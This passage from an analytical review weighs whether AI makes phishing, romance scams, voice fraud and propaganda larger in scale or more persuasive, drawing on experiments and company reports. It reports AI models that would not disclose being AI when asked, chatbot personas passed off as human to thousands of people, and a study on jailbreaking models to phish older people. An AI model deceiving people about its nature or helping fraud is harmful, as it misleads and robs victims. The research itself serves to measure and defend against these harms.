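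A senior security researcher instead wrote the emails to 100 randomly chosen people with public information. The researcher used the same information and invented senders as the AI, and had five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write. Other employees received one of two generic emails, either a familiar kind of password-reset message written by a human or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

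| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human, personalized | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI, generic | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human, generic | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, which is the share of emails sent. The other rows use emails delivered.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization by AI almost triples the click rate. Their own data suggest a smaller effect. The personalized emails went only to people with public information, while 86% of the people who got generic emails had none, and employees without public information also clicked less on the generic emails. Fortunately the researchers had sent generic emails to 600 people with public information as a check. These are the click rates when only people with public information count, with equal weight for those who had a little, a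 medium amount or a lot:

| | Generic | Personalized |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9% | 24.2% |
| AI | 6.8% | 10.4% |

On this fairer comparison, personalization made the AI emails about 1.5 times as effective and the human emails about five times as effective. These ratios are rough, because each generic figure is based on only about 300 people and the emails differed in topic as well as in author. AI's small lead among generic emails is a difference of only a few clicks.

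The difference between the two kinds of personalized email is harder to attribute to chance. With 99 emails delivered, the 95% interval for the click rate on human-written emails is about 16% to 33%, and the 10.4% rate for AI-written emails is well below it. The AI had the same information about the same kind of people, but recipients clicked less than half as often.

AI still produced clicks at a lower cost. At the Russian wage in the earlier profit model, $5.47 an hour, the seven minutes a human spends on an email cost 64 cents, and each click costs $2.63. With AI, a click costs 29 cents, so the same money buys about nine times as many clicks. In log terms, scale accounts for 138% of that increase and quality for minus 38%. A human would need 386 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to write to all 3,310 people in the AI group.

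The result looks very different for someone who would otherwise have sent the password-reset template. Sending the template to one more person costs almost nothing, so AI makes each attempt slightly more expensive. But it raises the click rate from 4.9% to 10.4%, so the gain comes entirely from a higher success rate per attempt.

### Why the two experiments disagree

AI matched the human expert in one experiment and did much worse in the other. Chance could explain the difference, because the smaller study had a margin of error of 28 percentage points and could have missed a human lead of 14 points like the one in Braunschweig.

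The human writers also had different tasks. The expert in the 2024 study wrote one email for a whole group, while the writer in the Braunschweig study tailored each email to its recipient. If personalization helps human-written emails as much as it appeared to in the Braunschweig study, the 2024 study compared AI at its best with a human who hadn't used the most effective technique.

The studies also chose their AI models differently. Heiding and colleagues tested several models and chose a leading commercial one. Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who avoids commercial services for secrecy and doesn't spend long comparing models, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound. It is unclear how much of the AI's 14-point deficit came from the models and how much from the skill of the one person who wrote the human emails. A different expert might have done much better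 or worse.

Participants' expectations can explain the difference in overall click rates. The university in Braunschweig announced the phishing training to its staff a week before the first emails and told them to delete anything suspicious, whereas the volunteers in the 2024 study were expecting marketing emails. Neither the 54% click rate in the 2024 study nor the 10% in Braunschweig is a good estimate of what a criminal would achieve. The Braunschweig trial also can't show whether AI helps phishing emails get past filters, because the spam filter was set to let every test email through.

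### AI against professionals, students and ordinary criminals

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers as the 2024 study, human-written phishing emails got more clicks than AI-written ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4's phishing emails in an experiment with 112 people. According to Czybik and colleagues, the GPT-4 emails reached click rates of up to 44%, well above standard templates, while emails by humans who used psychological techniques reached up to 79%.

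Czybik and colleagues also review three large tests inside organizations, all using unpersonalized AI-written templates. Weinz and colleagues sent emails to 36,699 people and found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, with AI messages sometimes doing better than traditional ones. Sniegowski tested specially trained models on 23,743 people and found that the models' emails often seemed more credible. Bethany and colleagues sent 9,129 people emails that appeared to come from inside a university, and found that AI did as well as communications professionals.

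AI that writes as well as a professional saves much less time per attempt on a template than on spear phishing, because one template goes to many people. If AI saves a professional 30 minutes on an email sent to 9,000 people, it saves 0.2 seconds per attempt. An attacker who already has a good writer therefore gains almost nothing in scale or quality from using AI for templates. An attacker who writes badly or doesn't know the language could gain a lot in quality.

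Few trials use weak writers as the baseline, although many real phishers probably are weak writers. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of text messages, is an exception. GPT-4 and student volunteers with no experience of phishing wrote personalized messages from the same simple prompts, and the students had limited time. Each of 25 targets then ranked 12 messages and marked the point above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'. We would expect a difference in this direction if AI helps novices write better, but in so small a study it could easily have arisen by chance. The targets also knew that the messages were part of a test, and people may not click on the messages they say they would. The targets did no better than chance at telling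 GPT-4's messages from the students'.

Real criminals' emails are another baseline. In a user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, people compared AI emails based on Instagram posts with phishing emails from an industry database of real attacks. The AI emails scored better on all eight qualities measured and aroused less suspicion. This suggests AI can improve on what criminals usually send, but the researchers never sent the emails to the Instagram users, so the study has no click rates.

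Heiding also took part in a trial on older people, who are frequent targets of fraud. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them one to three phishing emails, all written by AI. Some volunteers clicked, including on an email written by Meta's AI assistant. The trial shows only that AI phishing can work on older people, as human-written phishing also does. Because it included no human-written emails for comparison, it cannot measure a quality effect.

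### Does more personal detail help?

If AI improves the quality of phishing emails mainly by making them cheap to personalize, its effect on success depends on how much personalization helps. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having GPT-4o write all the emails, addressed to 180 American workers, with four levels of personal detail. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace, and the next three added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker's name and a shared project. The participants knew that the emails were fake, and said how convincing they were and what they would do.

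Each extra level raised the odds that someone would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest. If 20% of people would click at the lowest level, for example, about 34% would click at the highest. This quality effect is real but modest, and it comes from a survey. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level.

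Participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a request came through a channel their workplace wouldn't use. An AI that collects more facts also has more chances to make this kind of mistake.

The Braunschweig trial points the same way. Employees with little or moderate public information clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the personalized AI emails. Those with the most clicked on only 6.3%, hardly more than the 5.6% and 5.3% for the two generic emails sent to similar people. Czybik and colleagues found that the models made little use of the extra material. Typically fewer than a fifth of the words in a profile reappeared in the email, whether the profile was long or short. Similarly, the AI emails in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* contained between 17 and 50 names, places and other specifics, but only one or two of these came from the target's posts, and the AI had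 made up most of the rest.

The human author in Braunschweig may have had the advantage in noticing the one fact about a person that makes an email believable. Seven minutes is enough time to do that, and the models seem to have been bad at it.

### What better models would change

The models in these trials date from roughly 2023 to 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. Between 2023 and 2024 alone, the share of AI-written emails that Heiding and colleagues would have sent without changes rose from 25% to 71%, although the 2023 figure may come from very few emails. A leading model from late 2026 may no longer do worse than a researcher who spends seven minutes on each email.

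Suppose such a model matched the human's 24.2% in Braunschweig at three cents per email. For an attacker who would have written each email by hand, the quality share would rise from minus 38% to zero, and all of the uplift would still come from scale. Skilled spear phishers would gain quality only from a model that writes better emails than they do. Compared with the password-reset template, the new model would get about five times as many clicks from the same list of people, and all of that increase would come from quality.

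## Do AI-run scam conversations win more trust, or only reach more victims?

Unlike a phishing email, which needs only one click, a romance scam can take months of conversation before the victim pays anything, so labour is a large part of the cost. AI might do that work more cheaply, do it better, or both. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) looked for both effects by interviewing people who had worked in scam compounds and running an experiment in which an AI and a human each tried to win the same person's trust.

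### Inside the compounds

They studied romance-baiting, a scam with three stages that they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers contact large numbers of people, for instance with texts that seem to have gone to a wrong number. They ask the people who reply about their jobs and whether they have invested before, and drop anyone who seems poor or skeptical, because long conversations take a lot of staff time. In the Line, a worker poses as someone attractive and rich and chats with the target every day for weeks or months. In the Sinker, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest in cryptocurrency on a fake trading site. The site shows large profits and often pays out a little at first. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the scammers demand made-up fees.

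Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking victims, and 30 held more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers also mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 13% handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technology. The split may differ in other divisions.

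All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024, when the interviews began to cover AI, reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They mainly used it to translate, polish the tone of their drafts and write replies to messages they pasted in. Only a minority described pilots of more automated uses, such as one worker using AI to chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI running the whole Line stage by itself, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models.

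AI was helping the existing scam workers write faster and better. One syndicate's AI specialist said, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing." AI had not yet replaced the workers, which would be its most obvious effect on scale.

### Is translation scale or quality?

Gressel and colleagues found that ChatGPT let workers write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Translation lets the gang approach people it could not have approached before, which is a scale effect. It also makes messages to the gang's existing targets more fluent, which is a quality effect.

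Suppose a Chinese-speaking gang writes to 1,000 people in poor English and 1% of them pay, for a total of 10 victims. With AI, the gang writes fluent English and 2% pay. It also writes to 1,000 Spanish speakers, and 2% of them pay too. Attempts and the success rate have both doubled, so there are 40 victims, and each factor's log share of the increase is 50%.

But if the gang had already been writing to the Spanish speakers, in Spanish so bad that nobody paid, the number of attempts would stay at 2,000 while the success rate rose from 0.5% to 2%. The increase to the same 40 victims would then be entirely a quality effect. To classify translation, an analyst therefore has to know whom the gang was contacting before it had AI, not just how many victims spoke each language.

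### Seven days on WhatsApp

In the experiment, 22 people each chatted with two partners over seven days. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other was a member of university staff with six hours of training. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks and kept the conversation platonic.

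Instant replies in perfect paragraphs would have revealed that the agent was a chatbot, so the researchers made it wait before answering, split long replies into short messages, add small typos and go offline at night. It could also restart a conversation that had gone quiet.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform. If each conversation is an attempt and each installation a success, the AI succeeded in 46% of attempts and the human in 18%, which corresponds to 10 and 4 of the 22 people. Participants also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the partners were equally trusted). The AI's lead was clear for emotional trust and feelings of connection, but less clear for reliability (p = 0.076) and a scale of trust in online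 settings (p = 0.085).

At face value, this is a pure quality effect, because the AI succeeded 2.5 times as often with the same people and the same number of conversations. The trust result is fairly strong for such a small trial, but the app result is much weaker. Everyone talked to both partners, so the right test is a paired one, and its result depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the p-value is 0.03. If only three did, it is 0.07, and if none did, it is 0.18.

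The two partners also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, so some participants may just have wanted the productivity app more. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have ruled this out.

The human baseline is another problem, because it is hard to say whether the university staff were better or worse than the average scam worker. The staff had six hours of training, while a real scammer might have months of practice, and Gressel and colleagues accept that a syndicate's workers might do better. But real workers also handle dozens of conversations at once, and some of them copy and paste from scripts under threat of violence.

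Some of the AI's advantage might come from attention rather than skill. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to it, and one called it "a very good listener". A person with nothing else to do might match that, but no gang would pay someone to do so. The trial therefore doesn't cleanly compare the AI and a person at equal effort. Whether the advantage comes from attention or skill matters less to victims than to analysts, because an AI that can give everyone its full attention still succeeds more often per conversation.

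The participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the trial can't show whether an AI keeps people talking when they are free to ignore it. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 people identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that there were signs all week but nobody had a reason to look for them, in which case the AI's advantage might shrink as people grow more suspicious.

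No scam operators took part in the trial, so *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-enabled fraud, overstates the result when it cites the trial as direct evidence that AI "already outperforms human operators". Gressel and colleagues' own conclusion, that language models "may match humans in building emotional trust", seems about right.

### A larger test of closeness

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on 492 German university students. Each student spent about 15 minutes swapping answers to a series of questions with a partner. The partner's answers were ready-made. The researchers had collected them in early 2024 from six people and from PaLM 2, a Google model.

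Among the 322 students who believed their partner was human, average closeness was higher with the AI than with humans when the questions were personal (4.48 vs. 3.85, p = 0.028). With small talk, it was higher with humans (4.33 vs. 3.82), though this difference could be chance (p = 0.091). Across both kinds of conversation, the averages were nearly equal, at 4.15 with the AI and 4.08 with humans.

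A scammer in the Line stage wants personal conversation, so the first result is the relevant one. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI did well because its answers revealed more about its feelings and relationships. But the AI was inventing a character, as a human scammer would, while the humans in the study answered as themselves. A human scammer could presumably reveal just as much as the AI did. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI outperforms an honest stranger than that it outperforms a practised liar.

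Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones are probably better at this. AI can probably win at least as much trust as an ordinary person in an emotional text conversation. We don't know how much better it is than a working scammer.

### The 13% that people still do

Even an AI that handled every conversation perfectly would leave the gang with other work. Suppose AI took over all of the Hook and the Line for free. In a division of exactly 300 people, 261 would have nothing to do and 39 would carry on as before. If the gang retrained the 261 to do what the 39 do, it could handle 7.7 times as many cases:

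> maximum increase in cases = 1 ÷ share of work left to people = 1 ÷ 0.13 = 7.7

This ceiling assumes that all of the remaining work grows with the number of cases. Some of it probably doesn't, since a gang with twice as many victims doesn't need twice as many strategists. If 8 of the 13 percentage points were fixed and only 5 grew with cases, the ceiling would be about 18-fold. The original ceiling would fall to 4.6-fold if people still had to do a tenth of the Hook and Line work. It is also based on headcount rather than wages. If a senior specialist costs three times as much as a low-level worker, the same wage bill would pay for only 3.2 times as many cases.

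The most doubtful assumption is that the gang could retrain everyone. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the Sinker, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. If a gang can't find more such people, and those it has are already busy, automating the other work saves the cost of 261 workers but doesn't let the gang handle more cases.

Quality could still raise the number of victims in that situation, because the specialists would receive people who trusted the scammer more and were more likely to pay. The split between scale and quality therefore depends heavily on the bottleneck. If cases rose 7.7-fold and each was 2.5 times as likely to succeed, as in the trial, there would be 19 times as many victims. On a logarithmic basis, scale would account for 69% of that increase and quality for 31%. If the number of cases couldn't rise,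 quality would account for all of any increase. If AI were really only 1.25 times as successful as real scammers, quality's share with the full 7.7-fold rise in cases would be 10%.

### Voices and faces

Phone scams have a similar labour problem, because every call needs a caller. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested a voice phishing ("vishing") system that connected GPT-4 to speech recognition and a synthetic voice. The system phoned 240 people playing a company secretary, and 124 of them (52%) gave away a secret such as a password. The share was 77% among those given no warning about callers and 33% among those told that the company had already suffered such attacks.

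The participants had nothing of their own to lose, and no humans made calls for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the machine is better than a human at the job. It does show that a machine can do the job, and because the system could run many calls in parallel, it is evidence of a possible scale effect.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners each heard 16 recordings of scam speech and could not tell the synthetic voices from the human ones. A synthetic voice that passes for an ordinary caller's has no advantage over an ordinary caller, but the gang no longer has to employ one, so the gain is again in scale.

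Cloning a particular person's voice is different, because few scammers could imitate a victim's boss without AI. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), a review, describes a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. It also describes how an energy company lost €220,000 in 2019 to a caller using an imitation of a chief executive's voice. Live video used to be harder to fake, but *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that convincing real-time fakes are now possible. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) cites a CNN report that a finance worker paid out $25 million in 2024 after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

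Impersonation of this kind probably succeeds more often than an email in the boss's name. But the losses are so large mainly because the criminals picked someone who could move that much money, which affects the harm per success rather than the success rate. Spectacular successes also get more attention than failures. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) mentions two attempts that failed. In one, the target of a fake Ferrari executive stopped the fraud by checking something that only the real executive would know. In the other, a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan withdrew when the employer asked to meet in person.

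Gressel and colleagues found that workers in the scam compounds routinely use face-swapping software on short video calls to convince victims that the persona is real. The software raises the success rate if the gang would otherwise have refused the call and lost the victim, but only makes the call cheaper if the gang would have hired a stand-in.

### What AI companies have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of the scammers they have banned. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) is the clearest, stating that every scam operation the company had identified and banned that year "primarily used AI as a scaling and efficiency tool". OpenAI has since described more cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic (2025) reported on a romance-scam bot on Telegram. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the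 bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped non-native English speakers write emotionally intelligent messages.

These cases can be sorted by what the AI did, although most involve some of each effect.

| Case | Reported by | What the AI did | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investment firms, Cambodia and Nigeria | OpenAI | Wrote and translated messages, posts and web pages | Mainly scale |
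| Fake investors' chat group | OpenAI | Translated a staged conversation between half a dozen invented people | Both |
| "Date Bait", a fake dating agency | OpenAI | Ran a flirtatious "receptionist" chatbot and helped human "mentors" write demands for money | Scale at first contact, both later |
| "False Witness", fake law firms | OpenAI | Translated, imitated lawyers' style and forged bar membership cards | Both |
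| Mixed scams, Poipet in Cambodia | OpenAI | Created personas, translated and forged documents | Both |
| Telegram bot | Anthropic | Wrote warm, fluent messages for other scammers | Quality per message, scale through its many users |

OpenAI's verdict of "scaling and efficiency" is stronger evidence of what scammers wanted from AI than of what they got. The company sees what scammers type but seldom what their victims do, so it can't compare success rates with and without AI. A forged membership card that AI makes in seconds might still be the reason someone pays. OpenAI also judges that a scam's success depends significantly on how it reaches people, such as through targeted ads or mass texts, regardless of how much AI it uses.

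The Poipet network used ChatGPT to write job advertisements for "chatters" that offered flights, meals and accommodation. In 2026, then, a gang with access to a capable model was still recruiting people to hold conversations, which fits what the insiders said about cost.

Companies also have difficulty detecting scams that look like friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. None of the filters correctly identified any of them as scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, but for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking affectionate teasing for harassment. Meta's filter, by contrast, flagged 97.6% of dialogues from tax scams, which involve open threats. The romance dialogues covered only the Hook and the Line, the stages before the scammer asks for money, so almost every message was harmless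 on its own. The researchers also told three leading models to pose as a human, and none disclosed that it was an AI when asked in several ways.

The largest automated case so far shows the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas powered by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

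That is about 170,000 messages a day. A person typing one message a minute for 12 hours would write 720, so matching that output would take more than 230 people. The studio still hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media. It evidently found AI affordable for the rest of the work, but it got access through resellers, so its costs may not be typical.

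The 7.7-fold ceiling doesn't apply here because this business needs no skilled closer. Users who used up their quota of messages bought more with in-app coins, so the conversation itself brought in the money. Each user probably lost far less than a romance-baiting victim, who can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars. If closers remain scarce while conversation gets cheaper, more scammers may choose schemes like this one, which take a little money from each of many people.

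## Has AI made influence operations larger or more persuasive?

Unlike scammers, who can count how many victims paid, propagandists rarely find out how many people changed their minds. Most research on AI and influence operations therefore measures either how much the operators publish or how well their text persuades people in a survey. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measures both for a campaign that began using AI partway through.

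### A propaganda site switches to AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It had fictional journalists and mixed more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, in with thousands of ordinary news articles. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

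At first the operators copied the ordinary articles word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On September 20, 2023, they started using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because the published text sometimes included notes from the model, such as a reminder that an article favored Republicans and Trump. Other notes included importance scores for stories, which suggests that the operators also used AI to help choose them.

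The study covers the 22,889 articles that the site published from April to November 2023. Output had fallen in the two months before the site switched to AI, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before the drop. Daily output was still 2.4 times as high with AI.

The researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site began using AI and ten from after. They then surveyed 880 Americans, who each read an article and rated how much they agreed with its main claim. Articles from both periods were persuasive. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. If each published article is an attempt, AI multiplied attempts by 2.4 while the success rate stayed about the same, so roughly all of the increase in successful attempts came from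 scale.

The earlier articles were copied from professional writers at established outlets, so GPT-3's text was compared against a high baseline. The survey also compared different articles rather than two versions of the same one, and ten per period is a small sample. Nobody tested whether a slanted rewrite of a Fox News article serves the Kremlin better than the original, which would most directly measure what the AI added.

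Output rose even though copying an article is about as quick as asking a model to rewrite it. Wack and colleagues point out that the old sources were few and published a limited number of articles. With AI, the operators could take ordinary news, or news in Russian, and add the slant themselves. Rewriting also hid the copying, because searches for the new wording found no matches.

They also conclude that the site's topics broadened. The site did draw on more varied sources, and it wrote more about guns and crime, even allowing for extra coverage of Ukraine and Israel. But their main measure of topic diversity, which rose from 0.29 to 0.45, is an average of how many topics each article mixes, so it could have risen because the rewritten articles were less focused.

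Nobody knows how many people read the site, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. If a visitor reads one article a day, publishing 2.4 times as many does not persuade that visitor 2.4 times as often, so the result depends on whether one counts articles or persuaded readers. Most of the articles also served only to make the site look real. The few invented stories did the damage, and the study doesn't compare how widely they spread before and after the switch to AI. The study also covers only one site, and Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks into the AI period, which gave every news site more to publish.

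### GPT-3 against human propagandists

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on the same question, using the same generation of AI. In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 Americans about the claims in six articles from real Iranian or Russian campaigns. Some people read the original article, some read a GPT-3 article making the same point, and some gave their opinion without reading anything on the topic.

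| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Gain over no article |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3, every article | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, without articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3, with prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

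Without human help, GPT-3 achieved 83% of the original propaganda's effect. With edited prompts and the best of three articles, it achieved 123%. The second figure slightly overstates what a real propagandist could achieve, because the researchers picked the best articles using the same survey results that measured their effect. A propagandist would have to guess which article would work best or pay for a survey.

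For written articles, an old model roughly matched professional propagandists and saved most of their labor. Current models surely write better, but there may be little room to make a single short article more persuasive.

### Why conversation persuades more than an article

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which an article can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations changed opinions more than a 200-word message by the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

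Before AI, a propagandist who wanted to argue with a million people individually would have needed a very large staff. AI could therefore combine scale with persuasiveness in a way that articles don't, by holding a separate conversation with each person instead of sending everyone the same message.

The researchers also tested what made the models persuasive. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Giving it personal information about the user added less than half a percentage point on average. Extra training helped small models the most. In one method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version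 of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run such a model privately, where no AI company would see it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with competitive debaters and people who persuade for a living. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI was more persuasive by a clear margin. Slowing the AI down closed the gap, but using it to coach the debaters did not.

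| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with normal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Normal AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

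This is a quality effect, in that each conversation is more persuasive, but it comes from the number of claims. The normal AI shifted opinions by about 14 points with 37 claims, or 0.4 points per claim. The slowed AI shifted them by about 10 points with 12 claims, or 0.8 points per claim. The normal AI's claims were half as persuasive on average, but it made three times as many. A propagandist can get this advantage without a model that understands people deeply, but only if people will read 300-word replies.

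AI persuasion can also change behavior. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behavior most, so an operation seeking protests or votes can't assume that a model that changes opinions will also lead to them.

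Most of the change in opinions fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. For a lasting change, the people running an influence operation would have to keep the conversations going.

### What it costs to get someone talking

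All of these experiments used paid participants. To find out what a campaign would have to spend to get conversations in the real world, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a political chatbot. For $199.74 they got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message, or $3.63 per conversation. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation.

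Offering people $1 to chat lowered the total cost to $2.64 per conversation, but still only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the offer (0.9%) wrote two or more messages.

Chen and colleagues estimate that gaining a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with video advertising. The comparison relies on assumptions that favor the chatbot.

The researchers assume that a real advertisement has only 1% of its effect in a survey, the lowest guess among 12 experts, but that the chatbot keeps its full effect. At the experts' median guess of 14%, a vote gained by advertising would cost about $7.

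The cost of getting people's attention also affects how much of AI's benefit to a propagandist comes from scale rather than quality. Suppose a propagandist could pay someone $20 an hour to hold 14-minute conversations, at $4.67 each, or use AI at $0.05 each. Each conversation also needs $3.63 of advertising, so the totals are $8.30 and $3.68, and AI allows 2.3 times as many conversations for the same money. Without the advertising cost, it would allow 93 times as many.

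In the 2026 experiments, AI was about 2.7 times as persuasive as ordinary people. If the conversation were the only cost, the log shares would be 82% for scale and 18% for quality. With advertising included, they are 45% and 55%. These figures combine two studies, and people who click on an advertisement may not stay for 14 minutes. Still, advertising costs limit scale here, much as the shortage of skilled closers does in romance scams.

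The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such an owner could secretly change users' political views. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some of the others had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

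The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, those effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities for persuasion, the chatbot found one in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the message.

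Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 among people who received the message, double the overall figure but still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is much weaker than an argument. Some of the effect had probably also faded by the final survey, since the effect looked larger among people whose last opening came within a day of the survey.

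Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried harder to sway its users would risk losing them.

### Saying the same thing in many ways

Repeating a claim might also make it more believable. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which they call the illusory truth effect. Sending more posts to the same people could therefore raise the share of them who believe the claim, even if each post is no more persuasive on its own.

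Propagandists have long posted identical text from many accounts, but readers can see that the posts come from one source. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI paraphrases work better. The researchers had ChatGPT reword posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US election was stolen and one about a supposed plot behind the COVID-19 pandemic. They then showed 1,200 people the copied posts, the reworded posts or unrelated ones.

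The results give the idea only limited support. People who saw the reworded posts thought more of the public agreed with the false story (p = 0.022), while the copied posts had no clear effect on this perception. Neither kind of post clearly raised belief overall. In an unplanned analysis, the reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats (p = 0.046). On most measures, the reworded posts did not differ significantly from the copied ones.

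Many participants already disbelieved these well-known claims, so repetition had less room to increase belief. It might affect belief in a new rumor differently. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, doubt that the effect carries over well outside the laboratory, because it disappears when people distrust the source. They also cite a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less.

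A more certain benefit of rewording for propagandists is that it makes a campaign harder to find. Software for detecting AI text performed poorly on the reworded posts.

### What propagandists want from AI

People who work in the field describe the same benefit. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The Taiwanese interviewees worked against propaganda, for example as fact-checkers or officials. The Indian interviewees also included political consultants and influencers who produced campaign material.

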